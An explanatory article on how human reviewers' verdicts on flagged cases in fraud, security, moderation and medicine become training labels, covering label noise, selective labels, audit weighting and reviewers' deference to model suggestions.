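# Human review of automated decisions: how disputed flags become training data, and how inconsistent labels undermine it

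## How a review loop works, from flag to retrained model

Banks, online platforms, hospitals and corporate security teams use automated systems to flag cases that may need action, such as a payment with a stolen card, a network break-in, a post that breaks a platform's rules or a patient whose condition is worsening. A human reviewer examines the flagged case and records a verdict that the flag is right, that it is wrong, or that the evidence does not settle it. Engineers often keep that verdict as a label, the answer paired with a case when they train or test a model, and the next version of the system learns from it. Child welfare screening and chatbot training use similar arrangements.

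In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 publications and found that filters for security alerts commonly learn from analysts' past decisions. They also found that some systems reuse old verdicts to improve later filtering, but that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed verdicts back into the detector's settings.

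### Once round the loop

A hypothetical bank screens 100,000 payments a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its model gives each payment a score for its estimated risk of fraud, based on details such as the amount, the country and the card's recent history. The bank flags every payment that scores above a threshold it has chosen. In a typical month it flags 2,000 payments, of which 400 are fraudulent.

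Real systems often have more than one threshold. The payments company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, it treats a score of 75 or above as high risk and blocks the payment, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. A score from 65 to 74 means elevated risk. These payments go through, but the business can have a person review them.

The flags then enter a queue. At the invented bank, reviewers in two offices, North and South, share it. At Meta, each reviewer has a queue of posts to evaluate one at a time, as Meta's *How review teams work* explains. Stripe's *Review payments* describes a prioritised list from which reviewers can assign themselves cases, so that two people do not work on the same one. This saves labour, but it also means that a case tends to get only one opinion, and nobody finds out whether a colleague would have decided differently.

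Once the reviewer decides, the decision is stored as a label alongside labels from other sources. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how quickly these labels arrive in anti-fraud departments like the one at their employer, Booking.com. An investigator's label takes a few minutes to a few days, while outside notices of fraud, such as those from card issuers, take days or weeks. So a bank that retrains its model on Monday has the reviewers' labels for last week's payments but not yet the cardholders' complaints.

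Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, give an unusually full account of the retraining stage. Their system recommends a grade for each security incident, meaning a group of related alerts, and analysts at Microsoft's customers supply the grades from which it learns. A new model goes through these steps every week:

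1. The software collects past incidents and drops those that no analyst has graded. Where an incident carries several conflicting grades, the majority wins, and a tie counts as a real threat.
2. It trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on 70% of the incidents, uses 10% to choose the settings and holds back 20% as a test.
3. It compares the new model with earlier ones. The new model need not score higher, only within a few percentage points, because new security products keep arriving and performance moves about for that reason alone.
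4. It puts the accepted model to work on incoming incidents, in batches every 15 minutes, and shows analysts only those recommendations that clear a threshold set for 90% precision.

With that last threshold, the system makes a recommendation for only about 41% of incidents, and analysts must grade the rest without one. The tie rule in step 1 is a cautious choice for a security team, but it also skews the training data slightly towards threats.

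A new model generally needs a new threshold, since the same payment may now score 70 where it used to score 60. Some systems change only the threshold. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, a 2026 paper on visual inspection, cites work by Vishwakarma and colleagues in which verdicts on flagged samples adjust the threshold to keep the false alarm rate within a guaranteed limit, while the model's representation of what is normal stays the same. Retraining is more powerful but riskier, so Tax and colleagues recommend a cautious release. A company can run the new model silently beside the old one, or expose it to a small group of users first, and should be able to go back quickly if something breaks. Tax and colleagues also note that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain every day.

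When the next month's payments arrive, the updated system flags a somewhat different set, and the reviewers' verdicts on that set become the next batch of labels. The other 98,000 payments, which include 100 frauds, mostly go through unexamined.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well the bank's flags work. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 400 of 2,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of all frauds that the system catches, which is 400 of 500, or 80%. Accuracy would be of little use because a system that never flagged anything would still classify 99.5% of payments correctly.

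Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision. Suppose the bank lowers it and flags 4,000 payments, 450 of them fraudulent. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to about 11%, and the reviewers have twice the work for 50 more frauds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a missed fraud costs and how many reviewers the bank can pay.

A precision of 20% is respectable when the target is rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), investigators spent five months reviewing alerts from a new model and from older hand-written rules. They confirmed 23 of the model's 173 alerts, a precision of 13%, and 71 of the 1,925 from the rules, just under 4%. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports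 much higher figures. Three analysts read a month of live money-laundering alerts, and the yield was 89% for the new system and 61% for the rules it was meant to improve on.

All of these figures depend on reviewers' verdicts. Precision is easy to estimate from a review queue, since every flag in it gets a verdict, but recall is much harder because it requires knowing how many bad cases the system never flagged.

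### What a dispute looks like

A dispute is a recorded disagreement with a flag or with another reviewer's verdict. A reviewer's verdict that replaces the system's decision is an override. The form varies widely by field.

In payments, the reviewer approves a payment that the system marked risky. (The card industry also uses "dispute" for a cardholder's challenge to a charge, or chargeback.) At Stripe, most payments under review have already gone through, so approving one closes the review without changing anything for the customer.

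In security, the analyst changes the classification of an alert. Microsoft Defender has three main classifications for incidents. "True positive" means a real threat, "false positive" means the incident is technically inaccurate or misleading, and "informational, expected activity" covers things such as security tests and unusual but harmless behaviour by trusted users.

In moderation, by contrast, the objection often comes from the person affected by the decision. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *User Appeals* describes appeals by users whose posts were penalised, appeals by users who reported a post and saw no action taken, and reports that simply register disagreement and don't oblige the platform to review the decision again. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed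 internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. People mostly appeal when they believe the platform was wrong, so this figure is not the error rate for moderation as a whole.

In medicine, a radiologist may read a scan as normal even though the software marked a suspicious spot, or a doctor may dismiss a warning that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A biopsy or the patient's later course sometimes shows whether the flag was correct, but often the dismissal is the only record.

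### Slips, standards and kappa

Ndichu and colleagues use one symbol for whether an alert is truly malicious and another for what the analyst called it. This distinction is easy to lose once verdicts are stored in a database under the heading "label". Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels that the intended standard would give. A standard is the rule or level of evidence that a reviewer applies.

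Overall totals can look accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose the bank's reviewers confirm 360 of the 400 frauds among the 2,000 flags, but also mislabel 80 of the 1,600 genuine payments as fraud. The records now show 440 frauds, a precision of 22%, which is close to the true 20%. Yet 120 labels are wrong, and nearly one in five of the payments labeled as fraud is genuine.

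Some of this noise comes from slips that a reviewer would correct on a second look, such as misreading a date, overlooking a note on the account or clicking the wrong button. Noise also arises when offices apply different standards. For example, North might confirm fraud whenever it seems more likely than not, while South waits until the cardholder denies making the payment. Both offices could work carefully and still give identical payments opposite labels, and double-checking within either office would not reveal the inconsistency.

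Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) made a similar distinction. The company said that in theory two people reviewing the same posts would always make the same decisions. It audited a sample of decisions every week to find mistakes, but where judgments varied because a policy was not prescriptive enough, it clarified the policy. A reversal on appeal also does not necessarily mean that someone made a mistake, because, as TSPA notes, a platform may judge the appeal under newer guidelines than it used for the first decision.

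To find out how far reviewers agree, an organisation has to give the same cases to more than one of them. Say two reviewers at the bank rule independently on the same 100 flags:

| | Second reviewer: fraud | Second reviewer: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: fraud | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First reviewer: clear | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 flags, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would agree fairly often even if they ruled at random, so long as each kept to the habit of saying fraud a quarter of the time. Both would say fraud on 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the flags and clear on 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of them, which makes a chance agreement of 0.625. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two reviewers cover:

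kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, Ndichu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for their own screening of titles and abstracts, which followed written criteria.

Kappa doesn't show why reviewers disagree. In the table, the 20 disagreements are evenly split, with each reviewer saying fraud on 10 cases that the other marked clear. If the first reviewer had said fraud on all 20 and the second had said clear, raw agreement would still be 0.80 and kappa would hardly change, at 0.49. But that pattern, unlike the even split, would suggest that one reviewer is stricter than the other. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, since two reviewers who share a mistaken standard can reach a kappa of 1.

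### One verdict, two jobs

A reviewer's verdict decides what happens to one case. When the verdict becomes a label, it also affects how a model treats thousands of others. Training labels should all answer the same question, but a reviewer deciding a case has to choose a sensible action given the time and money at stake. The reviewer can therefore handle the case well and still produce a poor label.

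A reviewer using Stripe can approve a payment, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud. Both refunds return the customer's money, but only the last option reports the payment to Stripe as fraudulent. It also adds the card and email address to the business's block lists. Stripe mentions saving dispute fees as a reason to choose it. The company also recommends refunding payments that seem likely to end in a chargeback or an early fraud warning, and at the level it calls "high" the chance of that is 60%. Refunding these payments may well be good business, but if the reviewer reports them all as fraud, about four in ten of those fraud labels will be on payments that would have led to neither.

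The money-laundering analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* could put weak alerts under watch for a few weeks instead of dismissing them, because such accounts often showed suspicious activity within that time. Waiting is reasonable, but a training set that allows only yes or no labels cannot record it. A doctor's dismissal of a sepsis warning is similarly hard to label, since it may mean that the patient does not have sepsis or that treatment has already started.

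Security teams have this problem on a larger scale with alerts that are accurate but harmless. In its guidance for Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft advises analysts to classify such an alert as a true positive and then suppress it. The menu on the same page also offers "informational, expected activity", which would be just as reasonable. Either choice works for the team, but when analysts choose differently, the model receives conflicting labels for the same kind of alert.

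Freitas and Gharib report results that fit this account. In one region, their model disagreed with the customers' grades on 614 of 9,160 test incidents, and 498 of those errors (81%) involved benign positives, their term for informational incidents. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, both across and within security teams. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a set of incidents that several analysts had graded independently. Errors in which the model graded a real threat as something milder were rarer, at 2.4% of the test incidents.

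One remedy is to ask for the correction separately from the lesson the system should learn. In Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an AI system that classifies alerts by itself, an analyst who disagrees can change the classification and give a reason, which the software only logs. For email alerts, the analyst can also choose to teach the agent. The agent then rewrites the reason as a general lesson, which the analyst can check before saving. If the lesson conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar email, the software reports the conflict, and someone has to withdraw the old feedback, reword the new feedback or choose not to teach the agent.

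## Which cases reach a reviewer, and what the model never learns about the rest

Only cases that someone chooses to examine receive a verdict. The hypothetical bank examines 2,000 of its 100,000 monthly payments, so the rule that picks those 2,000 determines how many frauds it stops this month and what its next model can learn. Stopping fraud now can conflict with improving the next model, because the payments most likely to be fraudulent are often the ones the current model already handles well.

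### Spending a fixed review budget

Fraud teams commonly review the highest scores first. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) studied data from the payments company Worldline, where about 200,000 card transactions arrived each day and investigators could check 100. Checking the 100 riskiest is a sensible way to catch fraud that day. Over 15 days, 62% of the cards that scored above 0.99 were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards. But the resulting labels cover only the highest-scoring cases.

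Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) show in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that investigating only the most suspicious cases can leave a model wrong however many cases it learns from. In their simulation, an insurance claim had two characteristics, each between 0 and 1, and the true model gave both a weight of 1. The insurer started with guesses of 2 and 1, investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, updated the weights and repeated this 1,000 times. Every time, it chose a claim with both characteristics at 1. The chance of fraud in such a claim depends only on the sum of the weights, so 1.5 and 0.5 would fit as well as the true weights, and the estimates settled on wrong values. This is an extreme case because the simulated insurer could always find exactly the claim it wanted, while a real stream of claims would force some variety on it.

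Another rule sends reviewers the cases the model is least certain about, usually those with scores near 0.5. It comes from active learning, in which software picks the examples that people label. Labeling a case near 0.5 tends to change the model more than labeling another obvious fraud. When fraud is rare, though, most uncertain cases are legitimate. In the Worldline data, only 0.35% of cards scoring between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), a case study of analysts labeling redacted emails, warns that analysts are likely to be unsure about the same cases as the model and may find the work frustrating. If the analysts are unsure too, the rule also collects some of the least reliable labels.

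Uncertainty can also guide attention within a case. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct the boxes a detector had drawn around objects in driving images. Without guidance, people tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the doubtful ones alone. Another group saw colours marking the boxes whose position was uncertain, and shifted their effort to those. Their boxes overlapped slightly better with the correct ones (89.0% against 88.3%). They also took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7, although the evidence for the difference in time was weaker.

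A random audit selects cases regardless of their score. If the bank used its whole review budget this way, it would find about 10 frauds a month instead of 400, but its labels would be representative of all payments.

Most practical schemes therefore mix rules. The bank could review the 1,900 highest scores and 100 payments drawn at random from the rest. When it lowered its threshold in the earlier example, the next 2,000 payments contained 50 frauds, or 2.5 per 100. Skipping its 100 lowest-scoring flags might therefore miss three or four frauds a month, while the random 100 would turn up one fraud in about ten months. Alternatively, the chance of review can rise with the score. Revelas and colleagues drew claims in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, so a claim rated 40% was twice as likely to be chosen as one rated 20%, and every claim had some chance of review. In the same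 simulation, this rule recovered the true weights.

### When a review is worth its cost

A budget limits the number of reviews, but some cases repay a review better than others. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets out the arithmetic for moderating online comments. Let p be the probability that a comment is toxic. Each choice has an expected cost:

- Leaving the comment up costs C_fn × p, where C_fn is the cost of missing a toxic comment.
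- Removing it costs C_fp × (1 − p), where C_fp is the cost of removing a harmless one.
- Escalating it to a person costs C_h, whatever p is.

If nobody is available to review, removing a comment minimizes expected loss when p exceeds C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp). Yadav's main example sets C_fn at 5, C_fp at 1 and C_h at 0.5, so this threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167.

With reviewers available, leaving a comment up is still best when p is below 0.1, and removing it is best when p is above 0.5. Between those values, review is best. Its advantage is largest at the threshold, where the average loss is 0.83 for either automatic action and 0.5 for a review. The formula treats the reviewer's decision as final and correct. If reviewers make mistakes, the expected loss from those mistakes should be included in C_h, which narrows the range where review is best.

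### Disputed comments and costly errors

With these penalties, escalating a comment that splits people evenly is no better than removing it, since either choice carries a penalty of 0.5. Review reduces the penalty most for a comment that one person in six considers toxic, even though that comment is much less controversial.

Yadav tested whether a commercial model's confidence could be used to find either kind, on 142,658 comments that human raters had already judged. Yadav used the share of raters who called a comment toxic both as p and as the measure of disagreement, which was greatest when the share was one half. The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, each with a probability. One question was whether the comment was toxic, and six were about particular forms of toxicity, such as threats and insults. Yadav computed two signals from these answers. Confidence was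 the distance from 0.5 of the answer to the overall toxicity question, and spread was the average uncertainty of the answers to the six specific questions.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a signal ranks a random comment from the group you want to find above a random comment from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Here the group was the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. For costs, Yadav escalated comments in the order each signal gave and measured the area under the curve of cost against the share of comments decided automatically.

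| Order of escalation | Finding disputed comments (AUROC, higher is better) | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 0.457 | 0.504 |
| Widest spread first | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Ranking comments by the model's low confidence was slightly worse than chance at finding disputed ones. The model gave one sarcastic remark a 96% probability of being toxic, though only 30% of raters had called it that. Confidence was a better guide than spread for limiting costs, and ranking by spread barely improved on a random order. A perfect ranking would have scored 0.417.

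Escalating the answers the model was least confident about worked best partly by luck. The model overstated toxicity so badly that a raw answer of 0.5 corresponded to a true rate of about 0.24, fairly close to the cost threshold of 0.167. Escalating the answers nearest 0.5 therefore picked comments on which an automatic mistake would have a high cost. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, ranking by distance from 0.167 gave the same cost as before, 0.504, while ranking by distance from 0.5 gave 0.554, which was worse than choosing at random.

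A single confidence ranking therefore cannot serve both aims. Disagreement is highest at a probability of one half, whereas a review is most valuable at a threshold that depends on the costs. A well-calibrated probability, one that matches the observed rate, could produce both rankings through two different formulas, but raw confidence is not well calibrated.

The advantage of spread may not carry over to other settings. On 7,599 comments from another platform, rated for hate speech, the AUROC of spread for disagreement fell to 0.52. In a smaller comparison of 435 comments, the confidence of Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective, tracked disagreement well on its own, with an AUROC of 0.75, though Perspective's training data included the same collection. A team that wants to send disputed cases to people would need to test its signal on some of its own cases that several reviewers have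 judged.

### Selective labels

Under any of these rules, most cases never get a verdict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the true answer is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit, wildlife conservation and content moderation. Child welfare hotlines have the same problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates a setting in which the outcome is visible only when a worker decides that a call deserves an investigation.

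To state this formally, let X be the recorded details of a case and T its true answer, with 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. Let Z be 1 if someone examines the case and 0 otherwise. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), slightly adapted, the recorded label is

Y = Z × T

An unexamined fraud therefore gets the label 0, just like a genuine payment. A team can avoid this by training only on examined cases, but then, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, the model estimates P(T = 1 | X, Z = 1), the chance of fraud among payments like this one that somebody decided to examine. The bank wants P(T = 1 | X), the chance of fraud among all payments like this one.

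Two conditions together make it possible to get from one to the other:

1. Labels are missing at random. Among cases with the same recorded details, the chance of examination does not depend on the true answer, so P(Z = 1 | X, T) = P(Z = 1 | X).
2. Positivity, also called overlap, holds. Every kind of case has some chance of examination, so P(Z = 1 | X) > 0 for every X. The strict version requires this chance to stay above a fixed minimum.

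The bank's threshold meets the first condition because the software selects payments using recorded details alone, but it fails the second because a payment below the threshold has no chance of review. A hotline worker's choices may fail the first condition if, for example, the worker hears fear in a caller's voice that the database doesn't record. The investigated calls would then be more serious than their records suggest. When decision-makers see more than the data shows, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can only narrow the answer to a range.

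Differences between reviewers can sometimes help here. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that different people make different choices about the same kind of case. If North examines payments that South would let through, North's verdicts give some idea of what South is missing, as long as the two offices receive comparable payments. (A related approach, learning from cases on which experts consistently agree, belongs with the methods for combining reviewers' labels.)

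### Treating unflagged payments as clean

Among the bank's 98,000 unflagged payments are 100 frauds. If the bank labels all 98,000 as genuine, only about one label in a thousand will be wrong, but all the wrong labels will be on frauds the model missed. Suppose 60 of these frauds are small purchases by thieves testing stolen cards, a pattern the model scores too low. All 60 enter the training data as genuine, so the next model learns to score such purchases too low as well. The bank would also calculate a recall of 100%, because every fraud it knows about was flagged. Complaints from cardholders would later correct some of these labels.

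Even so, assuming that a few unflagged payments are genuine can be useful. Carcillo and colleagues added 1,000 random unexamined transactions a day to the training data, all labeled genuine, and precision among the top 100 alerts improved by 5.84%. With a fraud rate of about 0.2%, roughly two of each day's 1,000 labels would have been wrong. The added transactions probably helped because a model trained only on risky transactions has too few ordinary ones to learn from. Precision was highest when they made up 2% of the day's total and declined beyond that. Because their labels are assumed, they can't be used to measure how many frauds the model misses.

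### Random audits and inverse-probability weighting

To find out, the bank could audit 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged payments. It should expect to find about one fraud, since 1,000 × 100 / 98,000 ≈ 1.02. Each audited payment represents 98 unflagged ones, so each fraud found counts as 98.

This is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. The bank records π, the probability with which it selected each case, and gives the case a weight of 1/π:

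estimated number of frauds = sum of Y/π over all examined cases

Reviewers always examine flagged payments, so their π and their weight are both 1. For audited payments, π is 1/98. The estimate is right on average because each of these payments counts 98 times if it is selected and not at all otherwise.

In any one month the estimate can be far off. There is a 36% chance that the audit finds no fraud, and the bank would then estimate its recall at 100%. If the audit finds one fraud, the estimate is 80%, which is correct, and if it finds three, the estimate is 58%. The variance of the estimated number of frauds is approximately the sum of (1 − π)/π over all the frauds. Each of the 100 missed frauds contributes 97, for a total of 9,700. The standard deviation is therefore about 98 frauds, almost as large as the number missed. To reduce it to about a fifth of that number, the bank would have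 to audit about 20,000 payments a month, ten times its reviewers' present workload.

Training has the same problem. If the bank gives the audited fraud a weight of 98, that one payment counts for nearly a quarter as much as all 400 flagged frauds together. The model could easily treat accidental details of that payment, such as the shop or the time of day, as signs of fraud.

Auditing some scores more heavily than others can help. Suppose that 80 of the missed frauds are among the 8,000 payments just below the threshold, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 90,000. The bank could divide its 1,000 audits in several ways:

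| Allocation of audits | Frauds found on average | Standard deviation of the estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 98,000 | 1.0 | 98 |
| 500 near the threshold, 500 elsewhere | 5.1 | 69 |
| 800 near the threshold, 200 elsewhere | 8.0 | 98 |

An equal split finds five times as many frauds as the even spread and gives a steadier estimate. Moving more audits towards the threshold finds more frauds, but the estimate becomes as unreliable as it was with the even spread, because a fraud found elsewhere now has a weight of 450. One safeguard is to set a minimum selection probability for every group, so that no weight becomes too large.

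### What exploration costs

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) trains one of its main risk scores on randomly selected audits and leaves out the audits it chose because a return looked suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency selects about 15,000 tax returns a year for close examination through a random sample that covers different groups of taxpayers. Training on this sample largely avoids selective labels, but it requires the IRS to audit many people who have paid what they owe.

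Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both find underpaid tax and estimate underpayment across all taxpayers. They replayed the random audits from 2006 to 2014, using each strategy to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Their own method, Mixed in the table, groups returns by predicted risk, draws more often from the riskier groups and then applies inverse-probability weights. The last three columns show the average error in the estimated underpayment per taxpayer, how much that error varied over 20 runs, and the share of audits that recovered less than $200.

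| Strategy | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation | Fruitless audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

The mixed method reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference within the experiment's margin of error, and nearly eliminated the bias. But its estimate in a single run could easily be wrong by a third. A version that reduced revenue by another $1 million lowered the estimate's standard deviation to 24.5 points.

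Always choosing the tax returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money over the whole period, so the lack of deliberate exploration did not hurt revenue in this experiment. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns are so varied and hard to predict that this strategy explored by accident. They caution that such accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population.

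Exploration did worse in card fraud detection. Carcillo and colleagues tested their strategies on 12 million transactions over 60 days, setting aside 5 of the 100 daily checks for exploration. Choosing those five at random made detection significantly worse than always checking the highest-scoring transactions, and choosing the most uncertain transactions did not improve it.

Making five random checks a day means missing at most five frauds a day that would otherwise have been caught, but the benefit was tiny. Over 60 days, that is 300 checks, which would contain fewer than one fraud on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting quick gains from a very small random sample. It is much weaker evidence about larger audits or about using audits to measure recall. The researchers did not need audits for that purpose because their historical data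 already showed which transactions were fraudulent.

### Estimating performance when labels are late or missing

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, brought delayed and selective labels into one framework. They use an observation mask, a marker that is 1 if the label of case k is available at time t and 0 if it is not:

O_k(t) = [k + Δ_k ≤ t] × A_k

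Here k is also the time the case arrives, and Δ_k is the delay before its label. The bracket equals 1 once that delay has passed. A_k is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label and 0 otherwise. The available labels can be biased if either the delay or the choice of cases depends on the model or the true answer. If neither does, the labels are out of date but otherwise representative.

Prati and de Faria give each unlabeled case a provisional, fractional label instead of using weighting. If the model flags a payment with a calibrated fraud probability of 0.7, the software adds 0.7 to the count of correct flags and 0.3 to the count of false alarms. It replaces both values if the real label arrives. The software calibrates these probabilities on the cases that already have labels.

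Their main simulation reverses the bank's situation. It is like a lender that rejects the applicants it flags and so never learns whether they would have repaid. Every unflagged case received a label, but only a random 10% of flagged cases did. Recall calculated only from the labeled cases was 0.43 too low, because most of the correctly flagged cases were left out of the count while the missed ones stayed in. At the bank, the missed frauds are left out instead, so recall looks too high.

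Over 200 runs, inverse-probability weighting reduced the bias to −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Provisional labels did better, with a bias of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

Provisional labels were less dependable on real data. On a stream of card transactions where the researchers simulated the missing labels, they underestimated recall by 0.01 when the available labels arrived at once, but by 0.14 when those labels were delayed. Weighting kept the estimate within 0.005 of the true value in both cases. On network intrusion data, provisional labels recovered recall but underestimated precision by about 0.09. In a simulation where every label eventually arrived but positives took longer than negatives, they turned a nearly unbiased estimate of recall into one 0.055 too high.

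Weighting can make an estimate less precise. When the card-fraud estimate gave more weight to recent cases, it was effectively based on only 1.7 frauds, and its standard deviation rose to 0.41. Weighting can also bias an estimate if the selection probabilities are wrong. In one simulation, the chance of an audit depended on both the flag and the true answer, but the weights accounted only for the flag, and the estimated recall was 0.23 too high. A bank that plans to use weights should therefore record each payment's selection probability at the time of selection, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

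Provisional labels do not remove the need for audits either. The bank cannot check calibration in a range of scores without labels from that range, and it has none for any of its 98,000 unflagged payments.

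## How seeing the machine's answer changes the reviewer's verdict

Reviewers know that a system picked out the flagged case, and they usually see a score or a proposed answer on the screen too. At the hypothetical bank, a reviewer who opens a payment scored 92 sees the model's estimate before reading anything about the account. The resulting label reflects both the reviewer's judgment and the model's estimate, and the stored record does not show how much each contributed.

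### Deference, anchoring and over-correction

Deference means accepting the system's answer without judging the case independently. Anchoring means forming a judgment by starting from the system's answer and adjusting it too little. Over-correction means changing an answer that was right, often out of general distrust of the system.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure the resulting errors with two rates:

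undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

In the bank's earlier figures, the model wrongly suggested fraud for 1,600 payments and reviewers accepted 80 of those suggestions, an undercorrection rate of 5%. It correctly suggested fraud for 400 payments and reviewers rejected 40 of those suggestions, an overcorrection rate of 10%. Deference raises undercorrection and lowers overcorrection, so a deferential reviewer looks accurate as long as the system is accurate.

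The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong deference can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore gave only partial protection. The system was simulated and erred often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

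When reviewers defer to the model, their labels repeat its errors. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simple images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and the AI consistently misclassified those with a 40/60 split. People who worked with it made errors on those images and almost none on the others, and they kept making these errors after the AI's suggestions stopped. Averaging verdicts from more people who had all seen the same wrong answer would not remove such errors.

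It would, however, make the labels look more reliable. The two reviewers in the earlier kappa example disagreed on 20 of 100 flags and had a kappa of 0.47. If both accept the model's answer on those 20, they agree on everything and their kappa rises to 1, although neither has examined the hard cases more carefully. Beck and colleagues warn that studies that judge machine-assisted labels by agreement between reviewers may overestimate their quality for this reason.

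Anchoring is easiest to see when the verdict is a number. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so the deserved grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI. They then measured the average gap between the grade each teacher gave and the deserved one:

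| Deserved grade | Gap when a colleague proposed 5 | Gap when an AI proposed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 (the 5 is lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. So even when the proposed grade had a colleague's name on it, teachers on average removed only about half of the error in the harsh grade and a third of the error in the lenient one. These averages could mean that every teacher corrected the grade partway, which would be anchoring, or that some corrected it fully and others accepted it. The study also had no group that graded without a proposed grade, so some of the gap may reflect the teachers' ordinary grading habits.

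The AI label made a difference only for harsh grades. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, it widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap when the grades carried a colleague's name (about 14% without adjustment). For lenient grades, the difference was well within chance. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is weakly supported, because teachers gave those opinions after grading and, on average, rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

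Other professionals may not react to whether advice comes from a person or an AI. In a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought a specialist or an AI had written them.

When a reviewer's label is anchored to the model's answer, part of the model's error enters the training data. If a grading system is three points too harsh and teachers correct half of that, the next version trains on grades that are about a point and a half too low. Reviewers can't partly correct a yes-or-no verdict, so anchoring would appear as a tendency to agree with the system in borderline cases.

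Over-correction has received less attention, but it is also common. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the system, and others in which trust collapsed after a few visible errors even though the system was performing as well as expected. A low-precision queue encourages over-correction. At the bank, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 80% of the time. Over-correction damages the valuable labels, because each fraud that a reviewer wrongly dismisses is one the model had caught, and the next model learns to score similar payments lower.

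Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The second error can lead a reviewer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that one in five payments of some kind is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4. The reviewer notices that the purchase was made abroad, which is four times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, a 50% chance of fraud. If the model's high score is based on the same foreign purchase, it adds no new evidence. A reviewer who treats the score as separate evidence of equal strength multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

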